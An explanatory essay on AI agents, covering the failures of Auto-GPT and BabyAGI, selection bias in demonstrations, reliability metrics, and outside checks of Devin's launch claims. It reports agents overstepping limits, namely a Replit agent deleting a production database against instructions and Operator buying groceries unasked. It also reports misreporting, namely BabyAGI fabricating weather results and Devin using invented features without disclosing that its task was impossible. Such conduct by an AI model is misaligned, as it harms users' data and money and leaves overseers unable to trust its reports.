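# AI agent demonstrations, hype and the dispute over the pace of progress

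## How the first autonomous agents of 2023 worked and where they failed

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. On its own, a language model responds to a piece of text with more text and then stops. In an agent, the model's output names the next action, such as searching the web or changing a file. Ordinary software carries out that action and returns the result to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until something stops it. Engineers call this software a scaffold, and it also provides the agent's tools and memory.

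Agents of this kind reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that the Edinburgh-based developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. By 21 April, more than 100,000 GitHub users had given it a star, a kind of public bookmark. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* placed it ahead of the programming language Go. Meanwhile, users described runs that never finished. Han Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, cited some who had left it running overnight and found it still stuck in a loop.

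Auto-GPT was a prototype, an early working version that shows something is possible but that nobody should rely on yet. Most people first saw it in demonstrations, which were recorded runs that someone had chosen to post. Much of the disappointment of 2023 came from treating the prototype as ready for production, meaning regular use on real work, where failures have consequences.

### Auto-GPT's loop

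The user began by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The scaffold inserted these into a long fixed instruction, the system message, which opened every request to the model. The text, which the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2023) reprinted, instructed the model to decide everything "independently without seeking user assistance" and listed twenty commands and their arguments. The model could search Google, open a web page, read and write files, run Python code, start another agent or send a tweet. The last two commands were "do nothing" and "task complete". After some advice about self-criticism and efficiency came a template for the reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

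In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sent the model the system message and as much of the run's history as would fit. The model returned a block of text with fields for its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism and one command. The scaffold picked out the command and showed it to the user, who could type "y" to approve it, approve several commands ahead, type a correction or quit. After approval, the scaffold ran the command, added the outcome to the history and sent the next request. A "continuous mode" skipped the approval. The project's own description, *Auto-GPT*, which carries the name of Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, advised against that mode because the program might "run forever".

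Dan Chen, writing for the investment firm Sequoia Capital in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, spent an afternoon with the code and found little in it beyond "a light prompting layer running on a recursive loop". The apparent deliberation came largely from the prompt template. The model filled in a field for criticism because the prompt required it. That field reads "None" in the only step that Xiao printed, which came from an agent meant to build websites.

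An agent might be given the small goal of planning seven dinners for the coming week and saving them to a file with a shopping list. On the first turn, the model would probably propose a Google search for easy weeknight dinners, and the scaffold would return some links. On the second turn, those links are part of the input, and the model proposes opening one of them and supplies a question about the page, perhaps which dinners take under half an hour. A separate call to a language model searches the page's text for an answer. On the third turn, that answer is in the input, and if it contains a usable recipe, the model proposes writing it to the file. The agent then starts searching for the second dinner. At three turns per dinner and a few more for the shopping list, a run with no mishaps needs around twenty-five turns to reach "task complete".

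In *Auto-GPT*, the developer Dan Corin (2023) gave the program a very similar goal, to produce a menu and grocery list for a dinner party. It found an article with recipes and generated a question about which appetizers were easy to prepare and could be made in advance. The article did not answer that question, and the run got no further, although the page seemed to Corin to contain what the goal required. Corin then reduced the goal to finding one healthy recipe and saving it to a file. The agent went through the same site several times and returned Tuscan vegetable soup with a broken link. Corin could not tell whether the model had invented the address or the site had moved the page.

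### BabyAGI's task list

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had shared the other famous prototype on Twitter on 28 March. The pared-down version he put on GitHub, *babyagi*, had 140 lines, 105 of them code. BabyAGI worked from a to-do list rather than a growing history like Auto-GPT's, and it used three prompts repeatedly. The execution prompt gave the model the overall objective and the top task to respond to. The task-creation prompt gave it that response and the unfinished tasks, with an instruction to create new ones. The prioritisation prompt instructed it to return the whole list in a better order.

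After each execution, the script saved the result in a vector store, which served as the agent's memory. A vector store is a database that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that a search can return the entries closest in meaning to a query.

Kahn noted that Nakajima's original version of BabyAGI did not act on anything, but other developers soon built versions that did. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, a manual for programmers rebuilding the system with that company's tools, describes BabyAGI as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

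In the guide's sample run, the objective was a weather report for San Francisco that day, but the program had no connection to any source of weather data. The first task, to make a to-do list, led to five open tasks. The second was to gather the expected temperature range, and the model's output gave 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit as the range it had gathered. The list then grew to nine open tasks, including research into historical weather patterns. For the third task, checking current conditions, the model produced 65 degrees and clear skies, with a range for the day of 60 to 70. The run ended there because LangChain had capped it at three rounds.

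### Why the runs failed

The San Francisco temperatures show how later steps can build on a made-up figure. A language model without data can still complete the text that the prompt sets up, and this scaffold had no way of telling a measured figure from a made-up one. It stored both answers as results, then put the first into the task-creation prompt as the outcome of a finished task, from which the model was to generate the next tasks. Chen's example, in which an agent planning a child's birthday party tried to open a nonexistent file named "daughter_preferences.txt", was easier to catch because a file system can return an error. Made-up information did more damage when nothing outside the model could show that it was false.

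The two temperature ranges disagreed because LangChain's script did not pass the results of earlier tasks to later ones. Before each task, it searched the vector store for related earlier tasks but passed on only their names. The prompt for the third task could therefore mention that the temperature data existed without containing the temperatures. A later task to publish the report would also have started with only a list of names.

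Auto-GPT lost context for a simpler reason, which was that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, was about 8,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for the standard GPT-4 of early 2023. The system message took up part of the window on every turn. It also gave the limit of short-term memory as roughly 4,000 words and instructed the model to save anything important to files immediately. AgentGPT was a version of the same idea that ran in a web browser, and its developers wrote in *Memory* that agents tended to forget their earlier actions after a few loops.

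Once the record of a failed attempt has dropped out of the context window, nothing in the prompt steers the model away from repeating it. But agents also got stuck in loops while the record was still there. The model kept no memory of its own between calls, so its answer depended on the prompt, and a failed command often added very little to that prompt. Nearly identical prompts are likely to produce nearly identical answers. In one of Corin's runs, on investments, Auto-GPT kept downloading the same Forbes article. In another, it proposed "do nothing", received Corin's request for some stocks worth buying, and proposed "do nothing" again with an almost identical plan. Chen watched agents try to open a tweet, get an error meaning "not authorised", and go no further, because nothing in the loop suggested that logging in might help.

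Running agents on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model than GPT-4, probably made this worse. GPT-3.5 was BabyAGI's default, and Auto-GPT had a mode that used only GPT-3.5 for users without access to GPT-4. In *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user running GPT-3.5 reported that the agent repeated "Researching" or "Brainstorming" more than twenty times while working on an advertising plan for a nonprofit. So not all of that spring's complaints are evidence about GPT-4.

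Neither program could check whether it had finished. In Auto-GPT, the model ended a run by issuing a "task complete" command with a reason, and the basic loop did not independently compare the files with the goals. A run could stop too early or continue after it was no longer useful. BabyAGI had no such command. In LangChain's version, the loop ends only when it reaches an optional limit on the number of rounds. Without that limit, it would keep running even when the task list was empty.

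The task list was unlikely to empty in any case, because the task-creation prompt called for new tasks after every result and the prioritisation prompt prohibited removing any. In the weather run, each of the first two rounds closed one task and opened five. Ten rounds at that rate would leave forty-one tasks open, although a person could write the report after checking one forecast. Nakajima changed this in a later version, BabyCatAGI, which according to E2B's description creates tasks only once and then works through a fixed list.

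All these faults showed most in open settings, and the same design could do rather well under test conditions. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) reports that an Auto-GPT-style agent adapted to benchmark tasks beat models trained by imitation specifically for those tasks. GPT-4 gave the best results of the language models tested. But *AutoGen* (2023), the paper on another agent framework, reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the rules of MiniWoB++, a collection of small exercises in using web pages.

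Chen suggested why agents did well in research but poorly in everyday use. Research agents mostly ran in constrained environments with few possible actions, while Auto-GPT had to work across the whole internet, with its login pages, error codes and pages too long to read. On this view, GPT-4 already reasoned fairly well, and the weakness was in acting on that reasoning. The benchmark result fits this explanation, though the difficulty with MiniWoB++ suggests that a closed environment did not guarantee success.

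### What a task cost

Xiao worked out the bill in April 2023. OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4 and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. Xiao assumed that each step fills the window of 8,000 tokens, 80% of it with input and 20% with output:

6,400 × $0.03/1,000 + 1,600 × $0.06/1,000 = $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288 per step

Xiao estimated that a small task commonly took about 50 steps, which brings the total to $14.40. The price per step is a maximum, since the early steps of a run have short histories, and Xiao did not say how many runs the estimate of 50 steps was based on. Input accounts for two thirds of the cost because the scaffold resent the system message and the history on every turn. This made loops expensive, since users kept paying to resend the record of failed attempts. Xiao also estimated that a GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. At that rate, an agent looping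 for eight hours without interruption could take nearly 2,900 steps and cost more than $800 at the maximum price. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental charges of this kind were the most immediate risk of the new agents.

Xiao also complained that Auto-GPT could not save a successful chain of actions as a function for later use. A user who had paid $14.40 for the agent to find a Christmas recipe would have to pay the full amount again for a Thanksgiving recipe, even though the request differed by only one word. Developing ordinary software costs money, but the finished method then runs cheaply many times in production, whereas Auto-GPT repeated the development work each time.

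Agents used in production also have to behave consistently from one run to the next. In *The Perils Of AI-Powered Autonomous Agents In The Real World*, the GDELT Project, a large news-monitoring project, described testing agents and coding assistants on its own workload. In one exercise, the tools had to write a simple loop that submitted jobs to an outside service with a limit on requests per second. The team ran each tool five times from scratch. Every solution sent its whole quota in a burst at the start of each second, and when the team deployed one of the better ones, the service rejected 5 to 10% of submissions. In another exercise, the tools had to judge from live data whether to speed up or slow down, and even the best gave different answers when given the same data repeatedly. Someone watching a single run would not have noticed these problems. *Practical Considerations for Agentic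 LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) likewise attributed the gap between agent research and working systems to the unpredictability of the models.

### What the makers had promised

Neither Richards nor Nakajima presented the software as finished. Auto-GPT's description calls it "Not a polished application or product, just an experiment" and warns that it may perform badly in complex business settings, with a request that anyone who finds otherwise share the results. However, the top of the same page says the program will "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". The project accumulated GitHub stars within days.

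Nakajima's project began as a weekend exercise. People were asking ChatGPT for business ideas and then doing what it suggested, and Nakajima wondered whether he could remove the person and prototype an "autonomous startup founder", he said in Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*. It was his seventieth AI project. He said he built such things partly for enjoyment and learning, because the hours they saved would not have justified the time spent building them. A friend suggested the name, which alludes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Nakajima added a note to the code saying he did not mean to imply that this was AGI. The article that introduced the agent reads like a research abstract and includes the phrase "a wide range of tasks across diverse domains". GPT-4 wrote it from the code, according to a notice at the top of the copy kept by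 the Lifeboat Foundation, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*.

### What later agents kept

The loop, commands with named arguments and the pause for a user's approval all survived, but AutoGPT eventually dropped the vector store. Xiao had called it overkill from the start, because even a run of a few thousand steps leaves so few records that a plain search through all of them takes less than a second, while each call to the model takes ten. AutoGPT's later documentation, *Memory*, records the removal of four database options, with a plain JSON file among the choices that remained, and in 2024 AutoGPT's developers deleted the leftover memory code as unused. Similarity search also has a more basic limitation. It finds entries that resemble the query, but Dubach's *summarizing conversation history* points out that it handles sequences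 badly, and an agent needs to know the order of its actions and their results.

Later agents more often summarise their history when the context window fills up, or keep notes in files, much as Auto-GPT's system message had recommended. Angela (2026), in *The Death of the Vector Database*, names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among several that rely mainly on readable text files, though the article comes from a company that sells its own agent software. Nakajima's later version of *BabyAGI* instead stores working functions in a database and reuses them for new requests. This is close to what Xiao had found missing, but Nakajima still labels it experimental.

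The larger change was in how the models were trained. Chen had suggested in 2023 that developers might train models on the records of agents' runs, and AI companies later trained their models on long sequences of actions with tools, rewarding the sequences that succeeded. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI only prompted a general-purpose model to behave as if it had that training, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

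The old faults still occur occasionally. *Giving AI Agents a Long Memory*, a course page for Stanford's CS145, gives an example in which Claude Code, having lost the previous day's session, calls a function that does not exist. The page teaches how to fix this with a small database on the user's own machine. *Agent mode can enter infinite execution loop*, an entry in the public bug tracker of the game-software company Unity, reports that the assistant occasionally loops endlessly on a simple debugging task. The recommended workaround is to stop it and try again.

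## What one successful run proves, and what it does not

Viewers of the Auto-GPT and BabyAGI recordings could not see the runs that nobody had posted. An agent does not need to be good to produce a good recording under these conditions. Suppose it completes a task with probability p and its maker tries n times. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

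An agent that succeeds on only 15% of its attempts still has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85^20) of producing at least one flawless run in 20 independent attempts. On average, it takes about seven attempts to get the first one.

A viewer who doesn't know how many tries a video took learns very little about the agent's success rate. In twenty tries, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to produce at least one good run, but an agent that succeeds 15% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so too. The video is therefore only 1.04 times as likely to exist if the agent is the better one. If the maker had announced a single try in advance and promised to show the result either way, a success would be six times as likely from the better agent (0.90/0.15). Even then, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty successes in twenty announced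 tries would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

### Choosing the task

The formula describes repeated tries at one task, but the maker of a demonstration also picks the task. Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how much this choice matters. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

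An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average success rate but behave quite differently. The table assumes that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results vary.

| | One try | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture like GPT-5's | 50% | about 67% | about 33% |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

For the mixture, the middle figure is 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^8) and the last is 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^8. Retrying helps only where results vary. A maker who picks a task the agent always completes needs no retries and can truthfully present the recording as an uncut first attempt. A user whose task looks similar and takes just as long may still find that the agent fails on it every time.

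"Always" needs some caution, because METR runs each task six times. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass all six runs about 53% of the time, so in production it would occasionally fail some of the tasks that look safe. But the pattern extends beyond GPT-5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Nguyen and Fithian found 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

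### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the probability that all k attempts succeed pass^k. For a single task with a fixed success rate p and independent attempts, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the formulas as

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate pass^k and pass@k from n runs of a task, c of which succeed. The estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the same ratio calculated with the failures instead of the successes. With six successes in eight runs, pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 96%, and pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Evaluators then average these figures over the tasks in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

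Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task on all k attempts, in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites their best-known result, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight. The drop matters to a shop that wants every customer to get the right refund. An agent with an independent 61% chance on every attempt at every task would have passed all eight only 2% of the time (0.61^8), so GPT-4o must have handled a fair share of the tasks dependably and done badly on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends checking this gap, between the observed pass^k and the single-run rate raised to the power k, before treating repeated runs as independent.

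### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting every step right in a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Sceptics often use this arithmetic to explain why a model that performs impressively on short exercises fails at long tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes that an agent faces the same risk of failure in each minute a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom faces a constant risk of decay. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long. Success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length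 than a constant risk would imply.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish this either. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant error rate, also produces a curve that flattens, even though the risk within each task never changes. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones, and the average success rate then falls only as fast as success on the easy ones.

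The 37% figure also holds only if one error ruins the run. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 records of agents using desktop software and websites and identified 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them, just over half, without outside help. They recovered from about 55% of errors on desktop tasks and about 33% (66 of 201) on web tasks, though the web agent ran on a different model. Recovery is much rarer in small models. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on one graphics card, recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps.

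If an agent repairs half of its errors with no other drawback, a 1% error rate per step becomes an effective 0.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. At Qwen's recovery rate, the chance is 44%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the simple power formula as only a baseline. In its illustrative model, long-run success depends mainly on how readily the agent detects and repairs a mistake. The paper also notes that several studies fit models in which the risk of failure rises after an error, which would lower the chance of success.

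Longer tasks can also make the individual steps harder. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b on the same 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain ran to 96. In another experiment, most of Qwen's loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and very little from the request for more answers.

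Within the 48-step chains, errors also came faster in the second half. If they had continued at the rate of the first 24 steps, the share of fully correct runs would have been about 50 percentage points higher. Mental arithmetic gives an agent no feedback from the outside world, so the effect may differ in size in programming or web research. Still, the result shows that the 37% figure can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. The formula is a reasonable warning about long tasks, but not a reliable way to predict how a particular agent will do.

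### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, made the case against demonstrations in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine in its success rate, and that each additional nine, to 99%, then 99.9% and beyond, takes as much work as the first. He called this a "march of nines" and guessed that Tesla had got through two or three of them in his five years there. In about 2014, he had taken a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the product was close.

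Karpathy limited the argument to work where failures do a lot of damage. He included serious software, because a single mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel objected that self-driving teams had spent much of that decade on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Karpathy was not convinced that the models provide that much, but he agreed that software should spread faster than anything that has to work in the physical world.

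His rule is compatible with fast progress. If every nine takes the same amount of work, steady work cuts the failure rate tenfold at regular intervals, which is exponential improvement. Under the simple compounding formula, raising the success rate per step by less than one point, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. In Ord's original model, with a constant risk and a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the trend measured in 2025, an agent would gain another nine on a task of fixed length about every 23 months. Ord no longer holds the premise, so this illustrates the rule and is not a forecast.

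Nobody has good data on agent reliability at 99% and above. METR's 2025 paper found that the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, every 204 days compared with every 207. METR expects a similar doubling rate at stricter thresholds but does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Karpathy's rule for agents is therefore an extrapolation from self-driving cars.

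### Measuring reliability separately

In February 2026, a group at Princeton University published the most thorough attempt so far to separate reliability from average success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or how far repeated runs of a task agree in outcome, in the actions taken and in cost;
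- robustness, or how well an agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
- predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, which they define narrowly as how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm follows.

They divided these into twelve metrics. The February version covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The final version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. It ran every task five times, and in separate tests it reworded the instructions, changed the data formats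 and made tools fail 20% of the time. The agents also rated their own confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy (the average success rate) rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where the two newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were no more reliable than their predecessors. The agents mostly coped with broken tools, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could still make some of them much less accurate. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Someone who knows that an agent is right 80% of the time may therefore still have to check everything it produces.

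How well accuracy and reliability can be compared depends on how each is scored. In the score table of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because of how the team defined consistency of outcome. If p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, the score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that succeeds in all five or fails in all five scores 1. An agent's consistency score can therefore fall even as the agent becomes far more useful. The least accurate agent in the table scores 0.80, while one that succeeds about half the time scores 0.55.

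The team deliberately chose metrics that would not rise automatically with accuracy. Users may therefore be getting dependable results more often than in 2024 even if the consistency score is flat. Checking this would require tracking pass^k over time, since pass^k can rise while the consistency score falls.

The preprint also miscalculated this metric, giving a task zero unless all five runs agreed. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 in the preprint and from 0.55 to 0.87 after the correction, though the set of models also changed slightly. The team also closed three routes by which agents could have found GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark online. The general trend held after these changes, which counts in its favour.

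An outside review of the preprint on PREreview praised the framework but objected to the equal weighting of the metrics, the reliance on two general-purpose benchmarks and the use of an AI model to judge how harmful other models' errors were. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) addresses the complaint about weighting by adopting the metrics without a combined score and recommending a minimum for each, set before testing. A more important limitation for the present dispute is that the preprint's team used one scaffold per benchmark and has not yet tested Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the coding agents that many people use.

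In *New Paper*, a post about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They did not believe it, for much the same reason as Karpathy, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They thought that high-stakes unsupervised work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern, and that agents built on language models were not on course to reach it. Their measurements do not test that last judgement very directly, because no agent in the study came near that range.

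### When one success is enough

Sometimes the success rate does not matter, because a proved theorem is true however many attempts failed first. In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released a month earlier, also has a version for Lean, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

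A proof of this kind shows that the system could solve that problem, and that anyone who called such problems out of reach for AI was wrong. It does not show how likely the system is to prove the next conjecture, or how much all the failed attempts cost.

Selecting the successful run from many attempts is also useful when a program can check answers cheaply and reliably. If an agent succeeds 15% of the time, such a program will find a correct answer within twenty tries 96% of the time. For someone using that system, pass@20 is the right measure, and the discarded runs are only an expense. This doesn't work when an expert needs an hour to assess each result, or when each run has real effects, such as issuing a refund to a customer.

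### Failures are selected too

The selection formula also applies to failures. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and performs 1,000 tasks will fail at about ten of them, and the chance of at least one failure is above 99.99%. With enough users, even a very good agent will regularly make embarrassing mistakes, and people share screenshots of those far more readily than of routine successes.

Rabanser and colleagues opened their paper with cases of this kind. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Earlier that year, OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 on groceries after a journalist asked it only to find cheap eggs. These incidents are also existence results, and serious ones, because they show that the agents' safeguards could fail. We can't tell from them how often that happens. The PREreview assessment called such cases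 "systematic failures", but one deletion and one purchase cannot support that description without a count of the runs that went well.

The paper's third case is better evidence because the number of attempts is known. Ten journalists asked a New York City chatbot for businesses the same question, and it gave them differing, incorrect answers. Ten attempts at one question is still a small sample, and the journalists presumably had a reason to pick that question.

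### What a demonstration should disclose

A recorded run can be informative if its makers publish a few facts along with it.

- The number of attempts at the task, including those made while preparing the demonstration, and the outcome of each. "Three of twenty" tells a buyer more than the video does. It is better still to fix the number of attempts in advance.
- Any human help. This includes approvals, corrections and prompts that somebody rewrote after a failure. Karpathy suspected that driverless taxis relied on remote staff more than passengers realised, though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's system. In his words, "we haven't actually removed the person".
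- Who chose the task, from what set, and whether the developers had already adjusted the agent to it. The mixture in METR's data makes this at least as important as the number of attempts. The strongest arrangement is for an outsider to draw tasks at random after the developers have stopped making changes.
- The cost per success, with the failed runs included. At Xiao's 2023 estimate of $14.40 for a small Auto-GPT task, a success rate of 15% would mean $96 for each success, before anyone had spent time working out which run it was.
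- Cuts and changes of speed in the recording, together with the full log and the final files. An edited video can leave out an hour of looping, and it can end just before a viewer would have noticed that the result did not work.

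## Product demonstrations that outsiders checked

Outsiders can test a demonstration by looking up the original task, inspecting any code the maker has published, or using the product themselves. They did all three with Devin, a coding agent that the startup Cognition announced on 12 March 2024. Its launch included a benchmark score and a claim about paid freelance work, and the score held up much better.

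### The launch claims

Scott Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could plan and carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. Videos showed it building a website, fixing bugs and setting up the training of another AI model. Cognition, Devin's developer, had also tried it on "real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelancers, and Wu wrote that it could do those too. On SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects, Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model that was told which files to edit.

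Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explained the score. The company selected 570 of the benchmark's 2,294 issues at random, gave Devin up to 45 minutes on each without human help, and ran the projects' tests on the results. Devin passed on 79. A sample of that size implies a score of about 11% to 17% on the full benchmark, so the random selection does not explain Devin's lead over the earlier models. Cognition published the code Devin wrote and discussed two successes and two failures. It also warned that the comparison was not strict, because Devin could move freely through each project and the earlier models could not. The results therefore do not show how much of the lead came from a better model and how much from a better scaffold.

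Gergely Orosz (2024), in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, pointed out that the same score left about six in seven issues unsolved. Apart from the benchmark, the public had only videos and the accounts of people with early access. Orosz searched Cognition's website for signs that Devin had helped build it and found none.

### The Upwork job

The freelance claim rested on a video. The client wanted to run existing image-recognition models from a public code repository. 80 Level's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* (2024) quotes the posting, which asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it" on a server rented from Amazon, along with an estimate for the job. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence, about wanting to use the models, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin wrote and debugged code, ran a model, sampled the output and compiled a report,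 but it never produced the instructions the client had asked for.

Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the Devin demonstration video in April 2024 and did the job himself. He found that the repository's existing instructions still worked after a small change. According to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations* (2025), this took Brown 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and did not deliver what the client wanted.

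Brown also looked into an error that Devin was shown finding and fixing. Devin had created the file with the error earlier in the run, so it was repairing its own mistake. That is a useful ability, but viewers could easily have thought that Devin had found a bug in somebody else's code unless they checked the repository and saw that the file wasn't there.

Tangermann (2025), in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes Brown calling the run "kind of impressive". But Brown objected to the video's description, which invited people to watch Devin get paid for doing work. The video showed no client accepting or paying for the work, and Brown called the description a lie. 80 Level also reports that another critic noticed "road damage" in the search box on the Upwork page, which suggests that somebody had searched for that type of job. This is weaker evidence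 of a problem, since companies normally choose the examples in their advertising.

Brown's evidence refutes the claim that Devin completed this job. It is weaker evidence about Devin's abilities, because Devin never received the request for instructions and might have written good ones. Cognition had not answered ITPro's request for comment when the article appeared in early 2025. ITPro instead reported the company's published advice that users start with small tasks such as simple bugs, choose work they already know how to do, and tell Devin how to check the result.

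### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Cognition opened Devin to engineering teams in December 2024, with prices starting at $500 a month. In January, Husain, Flath and Whitaker of Answer.AI, an independent research lab, published the first detailed account of using it on a range of tasks, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). They counted three successes, fourteen failures and three unclear results in twenty tasks.

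The tasks came from the lab's own work. After two early successes, the team gave Devin more and more jobs and recorded the results. The team didn't choose the tasks at random or fix the list beforehand, and it seems to have tried each task only once, often with follow-up requests.

| Kind of task | Success | Failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
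| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

The first task was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation of both services and worked out that it needed credentials from Google. It then guided the tester through the menus, button by button, to create them. About an hour later it returned a link to a correctly formatted spreadsheet. The code was rather verbose, but it worked, and the tester had spent only a few minutes on the task.

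Another task was to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, so that they could share a database for testing. Railway does not allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying different approaches, some of which used features it had made up, and did not report the problem. The team recorded the result as unclear because the request was impossible, although a colleague who read Railway's documentation could have told them so and saved them the day.

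Some failures were also hard to see. Asked to create a simple colour theme for a website, Devin returned a link to a page that looked right. When the tester tried to change the theme, nothing happened, because all the colours came from the default settings. A recording of that page would have looked like a success. In another case, a team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

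The testers could not predict which tasks would work, since tasks similar to the early successes failed for reasons that emerged only later. None of the nine tasks on existing code in the table succeeded, but that could easily be a coincidence, because three successes placed at random among twenty tasks would all miss those nine about one time in seven. Because the team tried each task only once, it also could not tell tasks that Devin always fails from tasks that it sometimes completes.

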